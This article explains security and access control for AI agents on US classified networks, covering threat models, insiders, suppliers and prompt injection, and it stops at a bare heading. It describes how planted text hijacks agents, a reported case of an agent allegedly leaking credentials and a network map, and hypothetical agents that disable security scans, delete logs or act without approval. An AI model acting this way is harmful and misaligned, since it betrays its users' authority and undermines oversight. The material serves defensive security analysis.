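# Security and access control for AI agents on classified government networks

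## What classified networks are and which AI agents run on them

A classified network is a computer network that a government reserves for information whose disclosure would harm national security. An AI agent is a language model that is connected to tools, data and credentials and chooses its own steps toward a goal. The United States Department of Defense has made the best-documented attempt to combine the two. It opened an AI platform for unclassified work to its whole staff in December 2025, let them build their own agents there from March 2026, and announced agreements with eight companies in May 2026 to put AI on its classified networks. President Trump rebranded the department as the Department of War by executive order in 2025, but an official name change requires an act of Congress (DefenseScoop, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026), and both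 names remain in use.

How many agents now work with secrets is not public. The department's own figure, "hundreds of thousands of agents", belongs to the unclassified platform.

### Levels, clearances and need-to-know

The US government grades national-security information by the harm its disclosure could do: damage for confidential, serious damage for secret, and exceptionally grave damage for top secret. Hundreds of defence officials hold original classification authority, the power to decide that information should be classified in the first place. According to an Air Force notice of August 2026, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, these officials rely on outdated programs, make many errors and frequently classify too much. Software that controls access by label applies even wrong labels that an experienced analyst would recognise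 as absurd. In October 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of AI tools to help with classification, with a first limited version due within 180 days.

A clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that a person may see information up to a given level. To read a particular file, the holder must also have a need-to-know, meaning a current task that requires the information in it. For example, an officer with a top-secret clearance who plans fuel deliveries does not need to read a top-secret report on a foreign missile programme, so the report's custodian should refuse her. The most sensitive material is also divided into compartments, which are open only to people the government has admitted by name. Two colleagues with the same clearance may therefore have quite different reading rights, and a person's rights change when her job does.

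Controlled unclassified information, or CUI, sits below all of this. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) runs much of the department's network infrastructure. Its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) defines CUI as information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to safeguard. CUI includes material that directly supports military operations, and a good deal of it would interest an adversary.

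### Three networks and the gaps between them

The department keeps these kinds of material on separate networks. NIPRNet carries unclassified work, including CUI, and connects to the internet. SIPRNet carries secret material. JWICS carries top secret material and serves both the intelligence agencies and the military. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* describes both classified networks as air-gapped, meaning they are separate from outside networks and data crosses only by controlled transfer.

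The controlled transfer usually runs through a cross-domain solution, an approved device or process for moving data between networks of different classification. One kind is a one-way link that physically cannot carry data back. Another is a guard, which checks each file's label and format and looks for hidden content before passing it on. Sometimes a person must also approve the release. Moving data up, from NIPRNet to SIPRNet, can bring in malicious code, and moving it down can leak secrets.

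An AI model for a secret network must therefore run inside that network, where software cannot call the vendor's public servers, and every new version has to be carried across the air gap. Developers often test tools on NIPRNet before moving them to SIPRNet and JWICS, according to WIRED reporting cited in The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says*. An air gap does not protect against a malicious program that someone unknowingly carries across it. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, warned WIRED that code could behave normally on the lower network and do something malicious on the higher one.

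### Impact Levels and permission to run

The department grades the commercial clouds that hold its data by Impact Level. The level depends on how sensitive the information is and how much harm would follow if somebody stole it, altered it or made it unavailable.

| Impact Level | What the cloud may hold | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public data and unclassified data of low sensitivity | Internet |
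| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information | NIPRNet |
| IL5 | Controlled unclassified information and unclassified national security systems | NIPRNet |
| IL6 | Classified information up to secret | SIPRNet |
| IL7 | More sensitive intelligence systems | Outside DISA's guide |

DISA's public guide of January 2025 does not cover IL7, the last row, because it stops at secret and leaves higher missions to other policies. An outsider can use the guide to look up what IL5 requires of a vendor, clause by clause, but not what IL7 requires. The department still uses "IL7" freely in its announcements, and Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* describes the level only as supporting "highly restricted data".

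A cloud service needs two authorizations before it can run. DISA first assesses the service and, if satisfied, grants a provisional authorization, which it calls "an acknowledgement of risk". This authorization covers a specific product rather than the company that sells it, and DISA can revoke it. An authorizing official on the customer's side then weighs the risk to the customer's own information and accepts it by signing an authorization to operate.

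According to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), work on a version of ChatGPT for controlled unclassified information began in February 2026, and an OpenAI official expected it to launch in early July. It went live on 31 August. Military Times repeats a Defense One report in which a former official said that security testing for such a launch involves both the Defense Information Systems Agency and the National Security Agency.

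An Impact Level grades the environment that holds the data. It is much weaker evidence of how any particular agent later built there will behave, because an agent can misuse information even if the information never leaves an approved cloud.

### The parts of an agent

An agent consists of a model, instructions, tools, data sources, memory and credentials. A logistics officer, for example, might ask one to work out which units will run short of vehicle parts in the next 60 days and draft a message to the depot.

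When a user signs in, the system opens a session, which is a single use of one agent by one user. It gives the session credentials that determine what the agent can access. These may carry the user's own permissions or those of an account that belongs to the agent, and the agent's access can differ greatly between the two.

Next, ordinary software assembles a block of text and sends it to the model. The block contains the builder's instructions to the agent ("you help supply officers; cite the file for each figure"), any notes in memory from earlier sessions, a description of the available tools, and the officer's question. The model can only produce text, so it cannot open files itself. Instead, it writes a request in a fixed format to search the maintenance records for these units and dates. The surrounding software checks the request against the credentials, runs the search, adds the results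 to the block, and sends the longer block back to the model.

Supplying retrieved documents to a model in this way is called retrieval-augmented generation. The War Department advertised it as a feature of its platform at the launch in December 2025, along with a link to Google Search. An agent repeats the cycle, in a sequence that nobody specified beforehand. For example, the maintenance records may show a shortage of one gearbox, so the model looks up the supplier's delivery dates, then the deployment schedule, then the depot's address. It then writes the message and calls a tool that either saves it as a draft for the officer or sends it. A designer decides which of those two tools the agent has, and this matters more than the wording of the instructions because an agent without a sending tool cannot send the message.

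The data sources in such a case can be very large. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and ships the military's supplies, handles roughly 13 billion transactions, and the department's data programme spans 800 sources, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI*. The owners of that data are under pressure to share it. "The expectation from the top is that you are going to share your data," said Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office.

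Even a correct answer may be a problem, because it can reveal something that no single source document contains. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the security vendor Broadcom described nearly the same query, in which maintenance, supply, readiness and deployment data, each properly protected, combine into a list of the units most likely to be in trouble. Lee sells products in this market and his case is hypothetical, but security officers have long known this effect from paper files. An agent can produce it in one session, even if the user doesn't intend it.

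### GenAI.mil and its hundred thousand agents

Nearly all the public figures come from one platform, GenAI.mil, which launched in December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini, at IL5, for a workforce of more than 3 million. The services pushed their people to use it. Military Times reports that a January 2026 Navy memorandum made it the required platform for generative AI at IL5 and set a 30 April deadline for commands to switch. Navy guidance allows CUI on the platform but bars personally identifiable information and health records.

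Agents came in March. Bloomberg Law's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Google's agents would start on unclassified networks, where most of the users are, and later run on the secret and top-secret networks. The tool, Agent Designer, requires no programming. The user describes a task in plain language, and the software sets up the agent.

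By mid-April, less than five weeks after the tool came out, staff had built over 103,000 agents and recorded more than 1.1 million sessions, according to a Pentagon official cited in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*. Popular agents drafted after-action reports or staff estimates, the formal assessments of what an operation requires. The official said use was then averaging about 180,000 sessions a week. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* reports that another official, Jacob Glassman, put the number of agents at 100,000 after only two weeks, so it is uncertain how quickly staff reached that total.

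The 1.1 million sessions average out to about 11 for each of the 103,000 agents. That average overstates how much the typical agent was used, because a popular one may draw thousands of sessions a week. Ninety agents with 2,000 sessions a week each would account for all 180,000 weekly sessions. Many of the rest were presumably experiments that someone opened a few times and then stopped using.

Probably only a small fraction of the 103,000 agents run at any moment. If all 180,000 weekly sessions fall within a 40-hour working week and last ten minutes each, 4,500 sessions start every hour and about 750 are open at once. The ten minutes is a guess, but even at half an hour the number would be only 2,250, about 2 per cent of the agents that staff had defined. The department therefore counted mostly saved configurations, each consisting of a set of instructions, some attached files and perhaps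 a tool or two, which do nothing until a user opens them. Sessions measure activity, so they are the better guide to how much can go wrong in a given week. The configurations still matter because an administrator must be able to find, check and delete each one.

Close to 3,000 agents were created a day (103,000 in five weeks), so officials cannot have examined each one. The authorization to operate, which is an acceptance of risk, must therefore cover the platform and the limits within which all its agents work. An official made a similar point to Breaking Defense, describing "a framework that defines clear operational boundaries". The department has published little detail about the framework with which to judge whether those boundaries are tight enough.

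In May the War Department raised the figures to 1.3 million users and "hundreds of thousands of agents". It gave no new count of sessions, so outsiders cannot repeat the earlier division. Defense One's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026) reported almost 1.7 million users by early July. The total was more than 1.7 million on 31 August, when ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok joined Gemini. ChatGPT offers chat, files, projects and "custom GPTs", which are also named sets of saved instructions and files.

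Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI task force, said that one of these agents, built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, though that is the builder's own measurement. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes another official, who pays for a commercial model at home and said that government systems left him far behind: "I can't build agents. I can't have GenAI.mil inside my inbox." His complaint seems to conflict with the Pentagon's count of agents, and with the training in agent-building that the task force gave sailors at Pearl Harbor in July. He probably meant agents that connect to email and other software, which would require the programming access he said the platform lacked. If so, a large share of the hundred thousand agents can read and draft but have few ways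 to act.

### What runs at secret and top secret

The May 2026 agreements are with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. They cover deployment at IL6 and IL7 for "lawful operational use". When the department announced them, Federal News Network reported that it was unclear when the models would become available on classified networks or what the military would do with them. Mapes said he wanted GenAI.mil at IL6 and IL7 too, but at the end of August Military Times still described it as an IL5 platform, separate from the AI the department was developing and testing for combat operations.

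Commercial models were nevertheless running on classified systems well before that. Anthropic was the first AI company to deploy there. It then fell out with the department over contract terms that would have barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department designated the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic is challenging in court, and began to replace its models. Michael told reporters that by 10 September 2026 about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other vendors, and that all the work on Maven, the military's intelligence and targeting software from Palantir, had moved months earlier. He added that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT and found Grok faster. He was defending his own decision, so his praise is weak evidence of the models' quality, but the remark indicates that both were in use on Maven.

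A system can use a model without using an agent. Maven, for example, could use a model only to summarise reports, without letting it choose its next step. There is less evidence for the use of agents than for the use of models. In *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, Tucker (2026) reported in June on a tool meant to choose its own next steps. Hetrick's task force names Maven among the platforms on which it builds tools for units, but the agents he described publicly might all have run elsewhere.

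Army Cyber Command has given the fullest account of agents with substantial network access. Its Task Force Lexington, set up in April 2026 with nearly a dozen people, builds agents for the jobs in a cyber protection team, such as network analyst. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, described the procedure in October (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*). The agents train and operate in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the working environment, where people check their work and retrain them. The command gradually lets them into the Army's part of the defence network and loosens their limits as they improve. Eubank said none had "strayed to this point", but the programme was only six months old and no published tests support his statement. He did not give the classification level of the networks.

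The intelligence agencies have disclosed even less. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) describes the CIA, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency as reorganising to adopt AI quickly. MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race* reports that Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in September that the agency was already giving its officers advanced models. He did not mention agents. Allied governments run their own classified networks under their own rules, so the American figures can't be applied to them.

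The department has confirmed that commercial models work on classified systems, and the Army has confirmed that agents work on some part of the defence network. There is no public count of agents on SIPRNet or JWICS, and no public information on whether ordinary users there can build them as freely as on GenAI.mil. In November 2026 the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, and federal writing now uses "SI" instead of "AI". According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*, the new term covers the same technologies and the security rules have not changed.

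Official totals also leave out agents connected without permission. In October 2026 WIRED reported, citing unnamed sources, that a contractor for Accenture had used a personal account to connect Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to an intelligence-agency environment on NIPRNet, where it ran for about two months with administrative access. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit. The Vanguard USA notes that the company did not clarify who conducted the investigation.

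## Who could cause harm through an agent, and by what routes

A threat model sets out what an organisation wants to protect, who or what could damage it, and how. Security staff draw one up before they choose controls, because a control that keeps out a foreign hacker may not stop a cleared employee. An agent complicates the threat model because it holds real permissions, as an employee does, but takes its directions from text, some of which comes from people the agency has never met.

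### What there is to protect

An agent puts at least four assets at risk besides the obvious one, secrets. Credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that prove an identity to a computer) give whoever holds them access to further systems. A map of the network shows an intruder which machines are worth reaching and how they connect. Commanders depend on the integrity of what they read, and a quietly altered summary may do more harm than a stolen one. The fourth asset is the availability of the system when people need it.

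Hackers recently broke into Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud platform. *U.S. Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform targeted in hack*, a Reuters report carried by Global News, cites one source who said the hackers had reached the control plane, the layer from which administrators manage everything on the platform. The source compared it to a universal remote, which in theory could show the status of aircraft or the movement of spare parts. Reuters could not establish whether the intruders took anything, but the discovery of the break-in blocked updates to applications already running on the platform. It is unknown whether AI played any part in the attack, but an agent with administrative rights would have the same kind of access.

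Harm to these assets comes through trust boundaries, the points where data or authority passes between parties that trust each other to different degrees. An agent has more of these boundaries than most software.

| Boundary | What crosses it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User to agent | Requests | A user obtains something she may not see or do herself |
| Document to model | Retrieved text | Text planted in a document works as a command (prompt injection) |
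| Agent to tools | Calls made with credentials | The agent uses more authority than the task needs |
| Agent to agent | Results and delegated tasks | One agent treats another's false result as true |
| Compartment to compartment | Answers and summaries | Restricted facts reach people not admitted to them |
| Supplier to network | Models, tools, code, updates | A tampered component arrives with official approval |
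| Lower to higher network | Files and software | Malicious code comes up |

An agent may cross four or five such lines in one session, in an order nobody chose, whereas programmers decide in advance where an ordinary application will cross them.

### Four explanations for one event

Suppose an agent on a secret network copies forty reports on a foreign missile programme into a folder that half the command can open. An outside attacker may have planted an instruction or stolen the agent's credentials. A cleared member of staff may have asked for the copies so that she could read them later without being recorded as opening the originals. An adversary may have tampered with the model or one of the agent's tools before the supplier shipped it. Or the agent may have chosen the shared folder as the quickest way to finish a legitimate task.

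The four cases could produce identical log entries but need different remedies: closing the way in, investigating the employee, withdrawing the product, or narrowing the agent's permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from the cyber-security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In one of its scenarios, an attacker works through a trusted agent's identity, and detection is delayed because the audit logs look legitimate.

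### Outside attackers, who have agents of their own

On 30 November 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend US civilian government networks, issued an alert about agentic offensive frameworks, software packages in which a language model runs the stages of a break-in. CISA had responded to numerous incidents at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, but did not say how many or name any victims. CISA judged that the frameworks exploit the same weaknesses by the same methods as before, but let attackers work faster, target more organisations and try a wider variety of paths.

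The FBI had published more detail two weeks earlier about one framework, ARTEX, which attackers had used since at least August against targets that included government and defence. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, and that the operators needed little expertise. The security company CrowdStrike attributed about 140 breaches in 11 days to one Chinese group using ARTEX. Sources differ on the effect of a compromise of ConnectWise's backup service. The Vanguard USA article says it gave attackers access to more than 2,250 downstream customers, while Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) describes only attempted sign-ins to those customers.

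Expertise used to limit who could attack a government. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security firm Nextron Systems argues that obscure systems used to be fairly safe because skilled human attackers were scarce and concentrated on valuable targets. Agents cost little enough to run that attackers can use them to search everybody's forgotten servers and old code. For now, agents are also easier to detect because their frameworks give up stealth for speed, but this helps only defenders who can act on what they detect. Roth notes that an alert may take seconds while the decision to switch off a live system takes an hour.

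Less of this carries over to SIPRNet or JWICS than the headlines suggest. The FBI says that ARTEX contains no model and relies on outside ones, most often from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It could not reach them from inside an air-gapped network. An attacker would have to bring in a model and hardware able to run it, or find a model already installed. A government that puts capable models on its classified networks supplies such a model, along with credentials and a search tool. A sophisticated attacker is therefore more likely to try to take over the agency's own agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a compromised agent as an insider threat, because it can use its legitimate access to steal data or disable defences while appearing to work normally.

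### Insiders, and what an agent would have given Manning and Teixeira

Chelsea Manning was an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq with lawful access to SIPRNet. In 2010 she copied several hundred thousand documents, about 250,000 of them State Department cables, and passed them to WikiLeaks. One of the first to be published came from the embassy in Reykjavik and concerned Icelandic banking. Her clearance got her onto the network, and no control there checked whether she needed that information for her work.

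Jack Teixeira, who maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had even less reason to read what he took. His job gave him a top-secret clearance and access to JWICS. He looked up intelligence on the war in Ukraine and other subjects and posted it to a Discord chat group, first as typed text and later as photographs of printouts. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison the following year. The Air Force's inspector general found that members of his unit had noticed his interest in intelligence and had not fully reported it.

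Neither of them had an agent. Their broad access was enough to cause harm without breaking in, and an agent would have made that access easier to use.

Manning had to know which databases existed and how to query them, whereas an insider with an agent can ask a question in plain English and let it find the sources. Reading was an even bigger obstacle. At one minute per cable, 250,000 cables take nearly 4,200 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Manning took them in bulk and left the reading to journalists. David Lin, an adviser quoted by Breaking Defense (2025), says the two most time-consuming parts of a cyber operation are mapping the network and sifting through stolen files for intelligence value. He was discussing foreign hackers, but an insider also has to sift through files. An insider could have an agent read them all and leave with two pages of conclusions.

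This also makes the theft harder to spot. A download of 250,000 files stands out from normal activity, and a security officer can set an alarm for it, but twenty well-chosen questions to an agent look like an ordinary morning's work. A person can memorise two pages, so there may be no disc or printout to find.

An agent that reads only with its user's permissions doesn't give an insider access to any new documents, but it lets him use the ones he can already open faster. His questions to the agent may also reveal more about his intentions than a list of the files he opened. The worst arrangement is an agent that has a broad account of its own and answers anyone who asks, because it would give Teixeira's kind of access to people whose jobs never required it.

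Insiders also do damage through carelessness. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported in May that a CISA contractor had kept a public code repository containing credentials to several highly privileged government cloud accounts. An agent with access to a person's files can also read any credentials carelessly left in them.

### Suppliers of models, tools, code and labour

Government agents consist largely of models and tools made by others. Corrupted training data can bias a model's decisions, and a buyer who receives only the finished model is unlikely to detect this. Tools are easier to tamper with. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool under a name close to that of a legitimate one. They add that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, which a dishonest supplier can exploit. Some tools also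 load new packages while they run, so their code can change after an official has approved them. A closed network blocks such loading from the internet, but many organisations keep an internal copy of public software libraries, and a bad package in that copy would reach every agent that relies on the copy.

The people who build and maintain an agent could also cause harm through it. In July 2025, ProPublica's *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the department's computer systems. American "digital escorts" with clearances supervised the engineers but often lacked the skill to understand what they were doing. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort said. Within days, Microsoft announced that it had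 stopped using China-based engineers for this work. The same weakness would arise in any office where a junior employee approves code that an agent writes too quickly and skillfully for the employee to check.

Attackers look for the supplier with the weakest defences, and the FBI reports that they have used ARTEX to map which outside firms a target trusts. A simple lapse is often enough to let them in. ITPro's *Accenture contractor removed over blunder in lead up to FBI breach* describes how thieves stole sensitive personnel data through the FBI's jobs portal after a contractor failed to install a security patch. The stolen data reportedly included the home addresses of human intelligence operatives.

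Official labels are a poor guide to whether anyone has tampered with a model. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over terms of use. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*, the Financial Times reported that the National Security Agency, part of the same department, was using the company's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations despite the designation.

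### The agent's own conduct

An agent can cause harm without an attacker, a disloyal employee or a tampered component. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an Australian case in which an assistant booking gym classes removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not approved this, and the assistant could not undo it. A later section covers more serious incidents of this kind at AI companies. Vetting people and products can't remove this source of harm, so the only controls that apply to it are limits on what the agent can do.

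### The five risk categories in the Five Eyes guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners sort the risks by type of system weakness rather than by source of harm. Their five categories are privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Any of the four sources of harm may exploit or trigger a given weakness. The agencies illustrate the categories with invented scenarios from ordinary business, such as procurement and customer support. These scenarios show that the failures are possible, but not how often they happen. The examples below, which are set on classified networks, are also hypothetical.

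Privilege risk arises when an agent has more access than its task requires. For example, a command might give its planning agent one account that can read every folder on its part of SIPRNet, so that staff don't have to request access. A clerk who is not allowed to open the folder on a coming raid could then ask for next week's fuel orders and the purpose of each, and the agent would read the folder and tell him about the raid. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Stolen agent credentials are also a privilege risk, particularly when several agents share one key.

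Poor design can defeat permissions that were correct when they were set. The agencies' warnings about design and configuration include systems that check access once, at start-up, and then rely on the stored answer. On JWICS, an analyst might open a session in the morning, lose access to a compartment at noon, and leave the session running until six. Her agent could then keep reading the compartment's files for six hours after she lost access. Weak separation between agents makes this worse, because someone who controls one agent can move on to others.

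Behaviour risk covers an agent that pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted. In the agencies' example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require a restart. On a secret network, an agent responsible for keeping an intelligence feed current might skip the malware scan on incoming files because the scan causes delay. The agencies also include deliberate manipulation under this heading. In their scenario, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. One could equally call this a privilege failure, since a patching agent should not have write access to logs. This overlap is a reason to treat the categories as a checklist.

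Agents that pass work to one another create structural risk. For example, one agent might misread a ship's hull number in a satellite report, a second might put the ship into the daily summary, and a third might draw it on a map. A watch officer who sees the ship in all three places could take them for three separate confirmations, although they all rest on the same mistake. The agencies add that a small flaw in how agents hand over tasks can cause them to keep replanning and calling tools until the system runs short of capacity. On an operations floor, this could make the system unavailable when staff need it.

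Accountability risk arises after a failure. Suppose an officer releases a briefing to an allied navy, and one paragraph came from a compartment the ally has no access to. One agent retrieved the source, another condensed it and lost the marking, and a third assembled the briefing that the officer approved. Every log shows a valid action by a valid identity. The compartment's owner will want to know who else has received material in the same way, and nobody can answer until investigators find the step that failed.

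### "The network is air-gapped, so the agent is contained"

Cutting a classified network off from the outside is enough to guard against harm through an agent only if four things are true: information leaves only by controlled transfer, information leaving is the harm to worry about, everyone on the network may see everything on it, and nothing harmful gets in.

Isolation limits what can leave a classified network. An agent on SIPRNet cannot post a password to a public website, and an attacker abroad cannot keep sending it new instructions. This removes the easiest version of most attacks in the CISA alert, but people can still carry information out. Manning took files out on discs and Teixeira took them out on paper, both from air-gapped networks. An agent that condenses a thousand reports into two pages reduces how much a person has to carry.

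An agent can cause harm without leaking any data. Armed forces, for example, keep lists of sites that they must not strike. An agent asked to remove duplicates from such a list might delete a hospital because another one has the same name, and the result could be worse than a leak. An agent can also do damage by deleting logs, altering supply figures or crashing a planning system.

Need-to-know rules and compartments still limit what each person inside an air-gapped network may see. An agent that indexes a whole shared drive and answers questions from any user can quickly breach many compartments. The air gap doesn't prevent this because the information stays inside the network.

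Harmful code has crossed the air gap into classified networks before. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, disclosed in 2010 that a serious breach two years earlier had begun when someone plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop in the Middle East. The code spread undetected on both unclassified and classified systems. AI increases the traffic across the gap with each new model, tool and update, and the guard that inspects incoming files has no test for how a model will respond to a particular phrase.

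Agents may also weaken one of the air gap's benefits. Malicious code on a closed network normally has to follow a plan written in advance, because its makers can't reach it to make changes. A hijacked agent could explore the network and adapt without any link to the attackers. There is no public case of this on a classified network, so this is an inference from what agents do elsewhere.

Limits on the agent itself contain it better than an air gap does. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, describes the department's use of Claude as closer to a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. Claude appeared only in tightly controlled parts of a classified environment and was not connected to "effectors", the military's word for weapons and other systems that act on the world. Those restrictions would have protected the department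 with or without an air gap, but officials gradually give them up as they turn a chatbot into an agent.

### The reported Claude Code agent on NIPRNet

WIRED's report of 29 October 2026 about an Accenture contractor describes the closest public case, though an alleged one, to this threat model on a defence network. The report relies on unnamed sources. Accenture says the allegations "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit" and that it met its legal and contractual obligations. IBTimes UK notes that Accenture did not clarify whether its denial covers the alleged connection and data transmission themselves. The Defense Department would not comment on the status of its systems.

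According to WIRED's sources, the contractor wanted an agent to write code and start cloud servers in a live production environment shared by several intelligence agencies. The contractor gave their own login details to a personal Claude Code account, which reportedly gave the agent administrative access and let it bypass the normal login's security controls. The agent then saved code into the system on the contractor's behalf for about two months. To do so, it needed an internet connection, which NIPRNet has.

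WIRED says the agent "appears" to have sent the contractor's credentials and a map of NIPRNet to an outside website. Bot Mutiny's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Pentagon System to Personal Claude Code Account* (2026) keeps that qualification. TechRadar's *'It's 100 percent a national security threat'* calls the credential leak confirmed, which the other accounts do not support.

If the accounts are right, one careless decision by the contractor would have opened the way to all four sources of harm. The contractor was an insider, though none of the accounts suggests that they meant harm. They introduced a supplier that the department had barred its staff from using. Nobody is reported to have told the agent to send credentials anywhere, so it would have done that on its own during a coding task. An outside attacker might also have been involved, because the National Institute of Standards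 and Technology had flagged the website for a flaw that could let attackers feed instructions to coding agents and steal credentials, though IBTimes UK notes that there is no public evidence of anyone exploiting it here.

The system was unclassified but held controlled unclassified information. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, told WIRED that unclassified details can add up to something classified. Research by the security company Elastic, cited by MeriTalk, found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. By that measure, the two-month exposure was very long. Sources also told WIRED that Accenture did not initially report the matter to the government, and that the rules allow 72 hours to do so. Nobody has publicly established whether that duty applied.

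The Vanguard USA repeats WIRED's statement that there is no indication that hackers got into any secret or top-secret system. An air gap would have stopped the agent from sending anything to a website, but its code could still have been moved to a classified network with a hidden function, as Williams warned. To rule that out, someone would have to review two months of changes and separate the agent's work from the contractor's. If the agent saved its code under the contractor's name, as the account implies, the records may not show which changes were whose.

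## Instructions hidden in documents that an agent reads

In a prompt injection attack, someone places text in material that a language model will read, so that the model treats the text as an instruction. The attacker needs no account on the victim's system. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's software to approve it for interview. On a classified network, the hidden instruction may come from a foreign army whose documents the agent has to read.

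### Why models confuse data with instructions

A model processes everything it receives, including the builder's instructions and the retrieved documents, as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Developers insert markers to show where a document begins, and they train models to give its contents less weight. Because the markers are tokens too, they only make the model less likely to act on instructions in the document, and nothing in the model prevents it from doing so.

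SQL injection is a similar weakness in older software that programmers learned to fix. A visitor types a database command into a web form, the website pastes it into its own command, and the database runs both. The fix is to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database cannot run the text as a command. David C warns security staff who know this fix that language models have no equivalent and may never get one. OpenAI also conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

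Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to get a model to break its developer's rules, for instance to get help with a weapon. In prompt injection, the user is usually honest and someone else wrote the hostile text. A model can learn to refuse a request for nerve gas no matter who makes it, because the request is harmful in itself. An injected instruction may be simply to forward a message or update a record, which the agent routinely does for legitimate reasons, so to refuse it the model would have to work out who wanted it done.

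### Hardy's compiler and the major's agent

The underlying problem is older than language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers who used its compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there, but the billing records were in the same directory. A customer named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

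The operating system had checked that the compiler was allowed to write to the billing file. But the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and permits its holder to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for his own output file, but he could not give it one for the billing file because he would never have had one.

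An agent with a cleared user's access is in much the same position as the compiler. Suppose a major asks her agent to summarise a batch of captured letters, and a sentence in one letter leads the model to move a report into a shared folder. The letter's author has no rights on the network, but the agent has the major's, so the file server receives a valid request from a valid account. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as a way around authorization, in which untrusted content uses the user's authority. The paper notes that an agent needs permission to read an inbox, which is also a source of hostile text.

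An agent limited to its user's own permissions could not have opened the folder on the raid for the clerk who asked about fuel orders in the earlier example, because he was not allowed to open it. The limit doesn't stop the agent from following the instructions hidden in the letter, because the major is allowed to move the report.

Capabilities alone don't solve the problem either. Hardy's compiler had fixed code that would use each capability for one purpose, but a model chooses each action based on the text it is reading, including the letter, so it could pick the wrong capability as easily as the wrong file name. David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". Capabilities can still help if ordinary software outside the model holds and checks them.

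### How hostile text reaches a closed network

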